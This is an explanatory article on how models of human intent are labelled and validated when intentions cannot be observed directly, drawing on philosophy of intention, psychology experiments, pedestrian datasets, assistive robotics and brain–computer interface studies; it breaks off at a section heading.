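# How models of human intent are built and validated when intentions cannot be observed

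## What an intention is, and why it has no direct measurement

A model of human intent is a computer model that estimates what a person is trying to achieve from camera, sensor or text records of that person. Driving systems use one to judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross, powered prosthetic hands use one to pick the grip the wearer wants, and language-model assistants use something similar to work out what a request is for. Engineers fit these models to examples, each with an intent label, which is the value a dataset gives for the person's intention at some moment. In much of machine learning, people can check labels against ground truth, a record of the quantity itself. For example, a surveyor can measure the distance that a depth camera estimated. Intent labels can't be checked this way because nobody has ground truth for intentions.

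Suppose a woman stands at the kerb beside a bus stop. A car is 40 metres away, approaching at 40 kilometres an hour, and will reach her in a little under four seconds. She looks up the road towards the car, which is coming from the same direction as the bus will. She may intend to cross or be waiting for the bus, and a video of her could look the same in both cases.

Everyday speech does not separate the intention, the action and the outcome in this scene. Her intention is a state of mind, namely what she is trying to bring about. Her action is what she does, which is either to step off the kerb or to stay. The outcome is what results, and it also depends on other people. For example, she may step out and have to jump back because the driver never saw her. A roadside camera records the action and the outcome, but not the intention.

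In *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, Hung, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that an intention can succeed or fail, and that an outcome can occur without anyone having intended it. When two people reach for the same apple, for example, both clearly want it, but only one will get it. According to the paper, most researchers either tell people what to do or choose the training label by looking at what happened later in the recording. The second method misses every failed intention, a problem the paper calls "intention by outcome". At the bus stop, a woman who wanted to cross but gave up because no driver slowed would be labelled as never having wanted to cross. In a meeting, people who could not get a word in would be labelled as having nothing to say. Hung and colleagues consider this a real danger for women, whom earlier studies found to speak less.

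In robotics, too, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2026) found no clear general definition of "intention" in the papers they examined for *The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics*. Those papers used the word to mean the path a person wished to follow, a velocity profile, or the next object the person would select. These are mostly descriptions of actions, and a model that predicts them well may still be wrong about what the person wanted to achieve.

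### Plans for later and intentions for now

An intention is also more than a wish. In an example from Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, someone wishes to win the lottery but has no intention of playing. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) attributes the difference to planning. People plan ahead to coordinate their actions over time and with each other, and intentions are typically parts of those plans. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, even if he knew he could not do both. Intending both would be irrational, because they would not fit into one plan that he believes he can carry out.

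Bratman then distinguishes future-directed intentions, such as intending to start his car later today, from present-directed ones, such as intending to start it now, though neither guarantees that the car will start.

The woman at the kerb may have both kinds of intention. Her plan to get to the other side of the road this morning is future-directed. Stepping out now, ahead of this particular car, would take a present-directed intention. The two need different labels because they inform different decisions and change at different speeds. A system that plans routes around busy pavements could use the future-directed intention, and one value would probably be enough for the whole encounter. A car's braking system needs the present-directed intention, updated every fraction of a second. In *PSI*, a dataset of pedestrian encounters, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) complain that most earlier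 datasets mix the two. This produces false disagreements. One annotator answers yes because she wants to cross, and another answers no because she doesn't intend to cross in front of this car, though they may have read her in the same way.

Bratman also argues that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily that very thing. In his example, a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims a missile at a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, and it seems right that he hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he treated them alike, and he would then have intended two things he knew to be incompatible.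 A pedestrian who edges off the kerb to see whether a driver will yield may be in a similar position, since she is trying to cross but has not yet settled on crossing. So even labels that perfectly recorded what people did on purpose would leave some doubt about what they intended.

### Four obstacles to measuring it

The same movement can serve several intentions. *The motor theory of social cognition* (Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod, 2005) illustrates this with a surgeon, and Jacob repeats the example in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* (2008). Dr Jekyll removes appendixes from anaesthetised patients. Mr Hyde, who is the same man, makes the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed and awake, because he enjoys their pain. Jacob calls the command that guides the hand a motor intention. Jekyll and Hyde share this motor intention, but their purposes differ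 completely. In another of Jacob's examples, which is closer to what engineers meet, a person pressing a light switch may intend to turn the light on or off, depending on whether it is already on. The situation around the movement distinguishes the cases, so a model given only the hand movement has little chance of telling them apart.

Some evidence suggests that the movements are less alike than the surgeon story implies. According to Ansuini (2015), current theories assume that intentions and movements do not map one-to-one, which would make intentions unreadable from movement alone. Becchio and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *The case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2008). Using motion capture, they recorded thirteen people reaching for an object, grasping it, and either passing it to another person or setting it down on a concave base. The kinematics differed between the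 two conditions. This is evidence against the strict version of the surgeon story, but it is limited. A difference between conditions does not mean that a single reach is enough to identify its condition. Passing and placing also end in physically different ways, whereas Jekyll and Hyde cut in the same place.

The same intention can also lead to different actions, or to none. Psychologists call the failure to act on an intention the intention–behaviour gap, and they measure it by asking people what they intend and checking later what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, so stated intentions account for a little over a quarter of the variation in behaviour. It estimates that people act on their intentions about half the time. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) reports that, across studies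 of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of those who intended to act did not, and 7% of those who did not intend to act did.

Suppose 200 people are labelled as intending to go for a screening only if they went, and half of them intended to go. At the rates above, 53 of the intenders went and 47 did not, while 7 of the others went and 93 did not. The labels are therefore wrong for 47 of the 140 people who stayed away, about one in three, and for 7 of the 60 who went. Altogether, 54 of the 200 labels are false, and most of the errors are people who intended to go but were labelled as not intending to.

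The 47% figure describes health behaviour, where people have plenty of time to lapse, so it shouldn't be applied to a pedestrian at a kerb. The intentions were also self-reported in questionnaires, so some of the gap may come from people who overstated their resolve. But lapses happen over short intervals too. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do an intended act after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. The woman at the bus stop has less than five seconds before the car reaches her. Habit also weakens the link between intention and action, since a familiar place or time can set off a practised action without much of an intention behind it.

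A third obstacle is that people misreport their own reasons, which limits what we can learn by asking them. The classic source is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, virtually all of the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what would cause it, much as an onlooker would.

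In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of those trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to about a quarter. The rest mostly went on to justify a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

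Self-report may still be useful. Both experiments concern reasons for a choice already made, and the second depends on a trick. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more about their own plans than observers do. If the woman at the kerb says she was about to cross, she probably knows better than anyone watching the video. But if she says she held back because the car was going too fast, she may be inferring the reason. A questionnaire meant to produce intent labels therefore does better to ask what the person was about to do than to ask why.

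People find it even harder to report when an intention began. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, which Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu describe, volunteers made a slight hand movement whenever they wished and then said where a moving dot had been when they felt the need to act. Their brain activity had begun to build up several hundred milliseconds before the moment they reported. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that the early build-up may reflect random fluctuation more than a decision already made, and this is still disputed. A label based on a reported onset can therefore be uncertain by some tenths of a second, during which a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers several metres.

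The last obstacle is that intentions change during an encounter. Jing and colleagues hold that the general plan to cross usually stays the same while the present-directed intention shifts with the traffic. The woman means to step out, sees that the driver is not slowing, drops the idea, takes it up again when he brakes, and abandons it for good when the bus comes round the corner. A label that is right for one frame of the video can be wrong two seconds later. If someone interviews her on the bus, she may well give a single answer for the whole episode, probably one that leaves out her changes of mind. These changes also make the intention–behaviour gap harder to interpret. Sheeran and Webb list second thoughts at the moment of acting among its causes, and they find that an intention's stability over time is the best sign that the person will act on it. Some people who "failed" to act had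 therefore stopped intending to, and a record of one intention and one action cannot distinguish them from people who were prevented from acting.

### A hidden fact, or the best interpretation

All of this assumes that there is something definite to measure, as realists about mental states believe. On their view, when the woman looks up the road, there is a fact about what she intends, whether or not anyone could discover it. Bratman writes in that spirit when he calls intentions distinctive states of mind. So does Donald Davidson with his case of "pure intending", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A person may intend to write a book review before opening the book. She has taken no step that an observer could interpret, but it still seems true that she intends to write the review.

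Daniel Dennett defended a different view, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that we explain what somebody does by treating her as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and predicting that she will act accordingly. On his view, to have a belief or an intention is to behave in ways this method predicts well when it credits you with that belief or intention. Most attributions fail this test because they predict badly. But he allowed that two interpretations might credit a person with different beliefs or intentions and still predict her behaviour equally well overall, and he held that no deeper fact would then decide between them. In the case of Davidson's reviewer, he could point to the rest of her conduct, such as turning down another commission and keeping Thursday free.

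"Ground truth" means something different on each view. For a realist, it is the person's actual intention, which exists even though nobody recorded it. Labels are noisy estimates of that intention, so if two annotators disagree about the same intention at the same moment, at least one is wrong. On Dennett's view, the nearest thing to ground truth is the interpretation that best accounts for everything the person does, including what she would do in other circumstances. Two interpretations may do this equally well, and annotators could then disagree without either being wrong. Hung and colleagues lean toward Dennett's view in practice. They object to treating annotators who disagree with the majority as poor annotators, because one scene can support several plausible accounts of what somebody intends.

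An engineer does not have to settle the philosophical question, because the dataset has no record of true intentions under either view. The choice of view does affect how to handle conflicting labels. Keeping every annotator's answer is safer, because a realist can still average the answers later, while a majority vote discards information that is part of the answer on Dennett's view.

### Intention as a latent variable

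Statisticians have a standard way of handling a quantity that matters to a model and appears nowhere in the data. They call it a latent variable. In an intent model the latent variable is the intention, and the reasoning goes like this. To find how likely the woman is to step off the kerb, consider each intention she might have. For each one, ask how likely she is to step off if that is her intention, and weight the answer by how likely she is to have that intention, given what the camera has seen. Then add up the results. With a for the action, o for the observations and z for the intention, this is

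p(a | o) = ∫ p(a | o, z) p(z | o) dz

The term p(z | o) is the probability the model assigns to each intention z she might have in situation o. The term p(a | o, z) is the behaviour model, which gives the probability of each action a given that situation and intention. The integral adds up the results over all possible intentions, and it becomes an ordinary sum when there are only a few.

Suppose a woman at the roadside intends either to cross or to wait for the bus. Model A gives a 30% chance that she means to cross, a 50% chance that she steps out in the next three seconds if she does, and a 2% chance that she steps out if she is waiting. The probability that she steps out is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.164. Model B gives a 60% chance that she means to cross, but in Model B people who mean to cross are more hesitant and step out only 25% of the time, against 3.5% for those who are waiting.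 The probability is again 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.035 = 0.164. No number of recordings of this situation can distinguish the two models, because both predict that about 16 women in 100 will step out. Their predictions differ once the car does something new. If the driver slows to a crawl and nearly everyone who means to cross then goes, Model A predicts that about 30 in 100 will step out and Model B about 60.

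The recordings don't contain z, so labels must supply its value at enough moments to determine both terms. Each label must describe the person's intention at that moment, and the intention must be present-directed if the model will control a brake. The label must also be based on something other than the action it is meant to explain. If a dataset marks people as intending to cross whenever they later crossed, then the probability of crossing, p(a | o, z), is one for people with that label and zero for everyone else, and the formula reduces to a forecast of who will cross. Such a forecast may be accurate and useful, but it can't identify people who wanted to cross and didn't.

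## Labels from assigned goals: telling people what to aim for

The simplest way to get an intent label that doesn't depend on the action is to give the person a goal. An experimenter tells a volunteer what to aim for, records what she does, and uses the instruction as the label. The experimenter sets this label, called an assigned intent, before the movement starts, so it stays the same whether the volunteer succeeds, fails or gives up halfway.

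Most of these experiments vary the instruction and hold everything else constant. *The visible face of intention*, a review of research on hand movements, traces the approach to a study in which people grasped a disk and then either fitted it carefully or threw it. Their hands took longer to slow down before fitting than before throwing. The disk and the setting were the same, so the difference had to come from what people were about to do. In the latent-variable formula, the experimenter knows z and can measure p(a | o, z) by recording what people do under each instruction.

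The experimenter can be sure only of the instruction, though. Using it as an intent label assumes that the volunteer understood it, went along with it, and behaved as she would have if the goal had been her own. She may mishear the number of a target, or be bored by the hundredth trial and aim roughly at the middle. The third assumption is the hardest to defend, partly because an instruction makes the decision for people. If a researcher tells the woman at the bus stop to cross the road, her walk may look natural, but she no longer has to weigh the car against the bus, so the recording won't include any hesitation that weighing them would have caused.

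### Throws that miss

In *That was not what I was aiming at!*, Surendran and Wagner (2022) had ten people throw a ball at a grid of nine numbered zones. Before each throw the experimenter called out a zone, and that zone became the label. Each round covered all nine zones in random order. The participants threw 1,227 times and missed the assigned zone on 582 throws, or 47%. On 192 of those misses, the ball missed the grid altogether. The best thrower hit the assigned zone 74% of the time and the worst 26%.

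These misses make the study a rare test of whether a model has learned to recognize intention or only to predict outcomes. When people nearly always hit what they aim for, a model that only predicts where a movement ends will score as well as one that has learned something about its purpose. Earlier throwing studies left out the misses and then treated a prediction of where the ball would land as a reading of intent. If Surendran and Wagner had instead labelled every throw by the zone it hit, 390 of the 1,035 throws that reached the grid (38%) would have had a false label, and the 192 that did not reach it would have had no label.

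A chart above the grid reminded participants which number belonged to which zone. The consent form described the task but did not mention mistakes or facial expressions, since participants might have exaggerated their reactions to be helpful. The experimenter sat behind a screen, but participants still tended to glance towards it after a throw.

One network in their system tracks the ball for a few video frames around its release and predicts which zone it will hit. Another uses about a second of the thrower's facial expressions after the release to classify the throw as a mistake or not. If the throw is not classified as a mistake, the system outputs the predicted zone as the intended one. Otherwise, it outputs the zone that people most often aimed for when they hit the predicted zone by mistake.

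Random guessing would identify the intended zone 11% of the time. The system was right 25.3% of the time with its best camera view, from the front, and two human labellers averaged 33% on a sample of 50 throws from the same angle. Much of the difficulty was in seeing where the ball went. The labellers correctly named the zone it hit only 43% of the time, and the system 34%. If a sensor in the target detected where the ball hit, assuming that nobody misses would give the right intention for 62% of the throws that reached the grid. Knowing which throws were mistakes would raise this to about 79%, because the record of typical misses identifies the intended zone for 45% of them.

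It is less clear how much the faces contributed. The network's judgements of whether a throw was a mistake had a correlation of 0.29 with the truth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the reactions carried some information. But the system named the intended zone 25.3% of the time, and it would have done almost as well, at about 24%, if it had ignored the reactions and always treated its predicted zone as the intended one. This estimate assumes that its wrong predictions were spread evenly over the other zones.

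Surendran and Wagner also scored the system only on throws that hit the grid. This excluded the widest misses, so the set of intentions tested still depended on the outcome. The method also relies on a reaction, so it can't infer an intention until about a second after the throw. That may be soon enough for a robot teammate planning its next step, but it would be too late for a car that has to decide whether to brake.

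### Steering a robot arm, and changing goal on request

An experimenter can assign a change of mind as well as a goal. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, did this in a study of shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot while software infers the goal and adds its own commands. Twelve novices moved a robotic arm with a joystick, fetching objects in three tasks and pouring and placing in a fourth. In each task they had to complete every goal, then do one more trial in which they switched goals partway through. They pressed a button to mark the switch, so every moment of the recording had a label. The label's timing is only as accurate as the button press, and a switch made on request is probably cleaner than a real change of mind, when a person may hesitate.

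Jain and Argall compared four ways of inferring the goal. The simplest, which they call amnesic, uses only the arm's current distance to each object. A memory-based method measures how efficient the whole path so far would be as a route to each object. The other two update the probability of every goal as the trial goes on, and allow a 10% chance at each step that the goal has changed. RBII-1 uses distance alone, while RBII-2 also checks whether the joystick command agrees with a good route to each goal.

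One of their scores was the share of time a method ranked the right goal first, more than 30 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. They required a clear lead because help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help. The other score was log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal, averaged over the trial. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. With natural logarithms, a method that gives the true goal a probability of 80% scores 0.22 at that moment, and one that gives it 5% scores 3.0.

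When people kept to one goal, the memory-based method was right slightly more often than the others, though its advantage over RBII-2 was not statistically significant. When people switched goals, it often still assigned high probability to the wrong one, and its log-loss was significantly worse than RBII-2's. A test without assigned switches would therefore have made the memory-based method look like a good choice. The amnesic method was right least often, because it tended to settle on a goal only near the end. Both RBII methods shortened the tasks when they controlled the robot's assistance, and RBII-2 shortened them more.

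People had trouble telling the goal from the arm's movements too. Jain and Argall replayed 30 movements that an expert operator had recorded, and asked observers to name the goal or say that they were not sure. The observers were right less often than RBII-2, partly because they often chose to say they were not sure. They did worse on movements in which the operator had switched goals.

Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, extended the experiment to 24 people without motor impairments and six people with them. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths into commands. Jain expected goals to be harder to infer from the sip-and-puff device because it controls only one dimension at a time. For the six people with impairments, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick, perhaps because tremor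 or limited finger movement made its signals noisier. Only three of them used each device, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to recruit volunteers from the product's intended users. Jain also found that inference improved when the model's setting for how reliably a person picks good commands came from that person's own practice trials instead of someone else's.

Even a correct goal label leaves smaller intentions unlabelled, such as which way a person meant to push a joystick. Someone told to fetch a cup may push it the wrong way by accident. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) argues that a robot should respond to the command the user meant to give, which may differ from the one the interface received. Labelling intended commands would need a separate experiment in which the instructions specify each command.

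### Whether a grasp reveals its purpose

The experiment by Becchio and colleagues on passing and placing found that average movements differ between purposes. *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016), from the same research group, tested how well a single movement reveals its purpose. The researchers asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Infrared cameras tracked the hand until it had grasped the bottle. A statistical classifier using 16 measurements, such as wrist height and the gap between finger and thumb, assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right purpose.

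That figure comes from leave-one-out testing, which usually means training on all the movements except one and then classifying that one. If so, the classifier was trained on other reaches by the same person and might do worse with someone new. As with passing and placing, it may also have partly detected preparation for the next movement, though that would still help a robot that has to tell whether a person is going to pour or drink.

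Human observers did far worse. Cavallo and colleagues selected 100 movements that were typical of their purpose and showed them to 18 people, stopping each video when the fingers touched the bottle. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an observer rates a randomly chosen drinking reach as more drink-like than a randomly chosen pouring reach. Guessing would score 0.5. The observers averaged 0.608. A second group saw all 256 movements and averaged 0.531, not significantly better than chance. For a third group, the researchers used a model of the first group's answers to select the movements that people should find easiest, and accuracy rose to 67.7%.

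The main weakness is the selection of clips. The third experiment supports the claim that certain features of a movement guide people's judgements, but it can't show how readable ordinary reaches are, because the researchers had left out most of the hard ones. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports accuracies of 74% for drinking and 73% for pouring, in line with a model's predictions for those movements. The result for all 256 clips is more relevant to a robot or an annotator who has to deal with whatever movement comes next.

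Two other groups had trouble finding the effect. Naish and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's reaches differed depending on whether they meant to eat an item or put it down, but that observers could not tell which was coming. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, used more everyday scenes, filmed as if from across a dinner table. The videos showed an actor's whole upper body, with a hat hiding the eyes so that observers could not use gaze as a clue. The actor reached for a cup either to drink from it or to move it. Thirty observers had a median accuracy of 50.8%, which was only very weak evidence that they did better than guessing. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 50 people, registered in advance, and found strong evidence that observers could not tell the two purposes apart.

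These failures are compatible with the 92.3% figure, because a movement may contain information that motion capture records but people miss. However, the failures cast doubt on labels from annotators who see only the movement, since those annotators may be close to guessing.

An average near chance can also hide large differences between observers. In *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, a 2025 experiment, 40 people watched an arm grasp an object either to pass it to somebody or to put it down. Twenty were consistently better than chance, and seven were consistently wrong. Those seven could evidently see a difference between the movements but misinterpreted it. *Doing It Your Way* found that some people's movements are also harder to read than others', and suggested that this may depend on which two purposes an experiment compares.

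Most of this evidence also comes from forced choices, as *Kinematic priming of action predictions* points out. The observer knows that the answer is either drinking or pouring, for example, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no such list. More options make the task harder even for a classifier. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, a recent study of pairs of opponents, a classifier picked the intended action from movement 47.6% of the time, reliably better than the 33.3% expected by chance. A builder should therefore expect hand movement to help estimate intent, but should not count on 92% accuracy.

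### When to assign goals, and how to check the result

Assigned goals work best when there is a short list of concrete goals that people can adopt on request without changing much about how they act, such as choosing an object for a robot arm to fetch or a grip for a prosthetic hand to form. The method is a poor fit when the intention is itself a decision, such as whether to cross in front of a car. It also skips the step of finding the possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which a robot arm must work out which goals are likely in a scene before it can infer which of them the person has. In Jain and Argall's experiment, both the person and the robot had the list from the start, so a good score there doesn't measure how well the robot would handle a user who wants something that isn't on it.

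Researchers who collect data this way should keep the trials in which people failed. Discarding them on the grounds that the volunteer didn't follow the instruction brings back the problem of judging intention by outcome. It's better to ask volunteers now and then which goal they were given, and to drop only the trials where they had it wrong.

The frequencies need correcting too, because the experimenter decides how often each goal comes up. Suppose a classifier gets 92% of pouring grasps and 92% of drinking grasps right in a laboratory where half of the grasps are for pouring. At home, someone grasps the bottle 1,000 times, but only 50 times to pour. The classifier correctly reports pouring for 46 of those 50 grasps and wrongly reports it for 76 of the other 950, so only 46 of its 122 reports of pouring, or 38%, are right. The behaviour model hasn't changed, but p(z | o) has, and its value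 at home must come from another source.

A builder can test whether people act naturally under instruction, which matters for any device that is trained on instructed trials and then used freely, including brain-computer interfaces. The same people do the task in two halves of a session, with the same objects and sensors. In one half, the builder assigns the goals. In the other, people choose their own goals and privately note each choice before the trial. Half of the volunteers start with the free trials, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The builder then trains a model on some people's instructed trials and tests it on other people's trials of both kinds, scoring each goal separately because free choosers may favour one of them.

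Suppose the model names the right goal in 84% of instructed trials and 70% of free ones. The instructions may have changed how people move, or free behaviour may simply be harder to read. Training a second model on an equal number of free trials, then testing both models on the same free trials, can separate these explanations. If the second model also gets about 70%, free behaviour is harder to read and the instructed training data did little harm. If it gets 82%, training on instructed behaviour lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the product needs free trials in its training set. It also helps to check the gap for each person, since two or three unusual volunteers could produce most of it.

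Writing down a choice is a little like instructing oneself, so the free trials in this check may not be completely free. Researchers can partly address this by leaving out the note on some of these trials and comparing how long people pause before moving and how fast they reach with and without it. If the results are similar, the notes probably did not affect behavior much.

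## Labels from the person's reports, later behaviour and body signals

When nobody assigns a person a goal, evidence about it has to come from the person. She can say what she intends, her later behaviour may suggest it, or sensors may pick up signs of it in her eyes, muscles or brain. These sources can cover goals that no experimenter thought of, as well as decisions that an instruction would make for her, such as whether to cross a road.

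### Asking the person

The woman at the bus stop may have wanted to cross and given up. An interviewer can find this out by asking her a minute later, when the question can no longer change what she did. But a single answer from memory will probably leave out her changes of mind. She could give more detailed labels by watching the video and marking the moments when she decided to go or changed her mind. The video also shows her what she did, though, so she may infer her intentions from that instead of remembering them.

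People who think aloud say what they are doing as they do it, so each report has a time. Psychologists who study the method, following Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, distinguish between voicing a thought and explaining it. People who only voice their thoughts mostly do a task the same way but more slowly, while having to explain them may change how they do it. A volunteer in a kitchen should therefore say "blue cup" as she reaches for it, without saying why she prefers it. Even then, a model that infers the purpose of a reach from its speed would learn from unusually slow reaches.

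The third method is a prompt, such as "What do you want next?" on a robot's screen. It records the intention before anyone knows the outcome, so the intention is labelled even if the attempt fails. However, the question can create the intention. Asking people whether they intend to vote, for example, can make them more likely to vote. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect. A builder can measure it by prompting at random. Suppose a kitchen robot asks its user what she wants on 1,000 of 2,000 occasions, and she fetches a drink on 300 of the occasions when it asks and 220 of the occasions when it doesn't. Her answers may be accurate, but they overstate by eight percentage points how often she wants a drink when nobody asks.

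Reports are easier to collect when they are useful to the person giving them. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. When he tries to speak, electrodes in his brain record neural activity, which software turns into text. He then rates the text as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect, and he can fix it on the screen. The researchers told him to rate strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences. The software got 53.3% of them right, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct.

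He therefore confirmed or supplied the wording of about two sentences in three. For the rest, his rating shows that the text contained an error, but not what he had meant to say. A training set limited to confirmed sentences would also be biased towards short ones, because long utterances have more chances to contain an error. He may also have been more willing to fix a nearly correct sentence than a garbled one.

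His ratings could be wrong too, and nobody can check them for sentences he made up himself. Card and colleagues also ran tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen, to measure the software's accuracy. Since the intended text is known in such a test, a builder could have the user rate the output and count how many wrong words he accepts. The number may not be negligible, since many people in the choice-blindness experiment accepted a photograph they had not chosen.

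### Taking the later action as the earlier intention

The makers of a driving dataset cannot interview the thousands of pedestrians in it, but they can use hindsight labels, which treat what someone did later in the recording as what they intended earlier. *LOKI* (Girase, Gang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of traffic in central Tokyo, labels more than 28,000 road users this way in 644 scenes. Annotators marked each road user's current action five times a second, and the action four frames (0.8 seconds) later became the intention label. If a car is moving in one frame and has stopped four frames later, its intention label for the first frame is "stop".

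Once somebody has marked the actions, the intention labels need no further annotation, and anyone can recompute them for a different interval. Girase and colleagues define an intention as the way someone reaches a goal through a series of actions, so the labels are correct by their definition, although they describe actions rather than states of mind.

Such labels may still improve forecasts. Girase and colleagues' model predicts where each road user will end up, then their short-term intention, then their path. It beat earlier path-prediction methods by up to 27%, but it also used road entrances and the movements of neighbouring road users, so that figure doesn't show how much the intention labels contributed.

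As Hung and colleagues warned, labels based on outcomes miss intentions that failed. Suppose a woman who wants to cross a road waits at the kerb for four seconds, watching for a gap, but no driver slows, so she turns round and walks away. At five frames a second, she wanted to cross in 20 frames. If the dataset's only actions are standing, walking and crossing, and each frame is labelled with the action 0.8 seconds later, the first 16 frames are labelled as an intention to stand and the last four as an intention to walk. No frame is labelled as an intention to cross. Using her final destination as the label would not help either, because it is on the pavement where she started. A longer interval would capture the intentions of people who cross once a car has passed, but it would still miss hers because she never crossed.

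LOKI avoids part of this problem because its annotators could mark a pedestrian as "waiting to cross". This label is an annotator's judgement about what the pedestrian wants, based on watching her stand there rather than on what she does in later frames.

Hindsight labels record what a person did next, so a pedestrian who wants to cross but waits for an oncoming car is labelled "about to stand". That label may be good enough for deciding whether the car should brake, since she was not going to step out while it kept coming, but it is a poor guide to what she would do if the car slowed down. Suppose 200 people at a kerb want to cross and another 200 are waiting for a bus. The approaching driver slows for half of each group. Of the 100 people who want to cross in each case, 90 cross when he slows and 10 cross when he doesn't. Nobody waiting for the bus crosses. Half the people want to cross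 in both situations, but the hindsight labels put the share at 45% when the driver slows and 5% when he doesn't.

A model trained on these labels would learn that people rarely want to cross in front of a car that keeps its speed. If the model then controlled a car, the car could keep its speed because the model predicted that a pedestrian did not intend to cross. The pedestrian would stay where she was, and the new recording would seem to confirm the prediction.

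Marking the intention as unknown is safer whenever something may have prevented the action. Among the 200 people for whom the driver did not slow, 10 crossed and 190 would have no label, so the share who wanted to cross could be anything from 5% to 100%. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but it accurately reflects how little the recording reveals, and the builder can use it to decide where to spend money on interviews or annotators.

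### Intended movement without visible movement

Inferring intent from later behaviour is more reliable when people can usually finish what they start and can signal that they have done so. Both are often true of someone typing with a brain–computer interface. People with tetraplegia, who have lost the use of their arms and legs, can move a cursor by imagining or attempting a hand movement. Electrodes in the motor cortex record the activity, and a program called a decoder converts it into cursor movement. To fit the decoder, engineers need to know which way the person was trying to move at each moment, but they have no arm movement to compare it with. The standard solution is to assign an intent by showing a target on the screen and assuming that the user is trying to move the cursor straight towards it.

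The decoder soon becomes inaccurate, because the electrodes move slightly and neurons change how they respond. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 sessions with a man known as T5. One or two weeks after fitting, an uncorrected decoder typically pulled the cursor to one side about 79% as strongly as his greatest effort. The decoder can be refitted with new targets, but the user has to stop what he is doing each time.

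In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015) got the labels from ordinary typing, using a method they call retrospective target inference. The user types whatever he likes with the current decoder while the computer stores his brain activity and the cursor's position. When he selects a key, the software assumes that he had been trying to reach it. For each fraction of a second of stored data, it then labels the intended direction as a straight line from the cursor to that key.

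For example, suppose the cursor was 300 pixels to the left of the key and 400 pixels below it, and the old decoder moved it directly to the right. The label gives the user's intended direction as about 53° above the horizontal. The software treats the brain activity from that moment as an example of an attempt to move in that direction. After enough typing, it fits a new decoder to all the examples, usually from the latest 20 minutes to an hour, and the user switches to it.

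However, he may not have been trying to move the whole time. He could have been reading, or thinking of the next word. Jarosiewicz and colleagues therefore used only the last five seconds before each selection, and only moments when the cursor was getting closer to the selected key. They also left out data from when the cursor was very near the key or the selection was about to happen. These rules are guesses about when a person is trying to move. Keeping only moments when the cursor was getting closer also discards those when the decoder sent it the wrong way, which are some of the most important for training the decoder.

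Four people took part, two with ALS and two who had had strokes. Across 19 sessions, they typed an average of 12.0 correct characters a minute with decoders fitted to inferred labels and 11.4 with decoders fitted to assigned targets. The difference could be due to chance, so the inferred labels seem to have worked about as well as the assigned ones. The comparison is imperfect because participants always used the decoder fitted to assigned targets first, so they had more practice by the time they switched but may also have been more tired.

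The researchers also tested the method over longer periods, together with one correction that tracked changes in the neurons' average activity and another that subtracted any steady pull on the cursor. In five sessions of one to two hours or more, two participants typed without slowing down. When the researchers turned off all three methods for one session with each participant, typing got slower. One participant lost almost all control, but recovered when the researchers restored only the two corrections. Those corrections were therefore probably the main reason typing speed held up over a couple of hours, and refitting matters more over days. One woman used the full system in six sessions over 42 days without repeating the exercise with assigned targets after the first day. The series ended when the system could no longer detect her clicks reliably.

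### When the selected key was the wrong one

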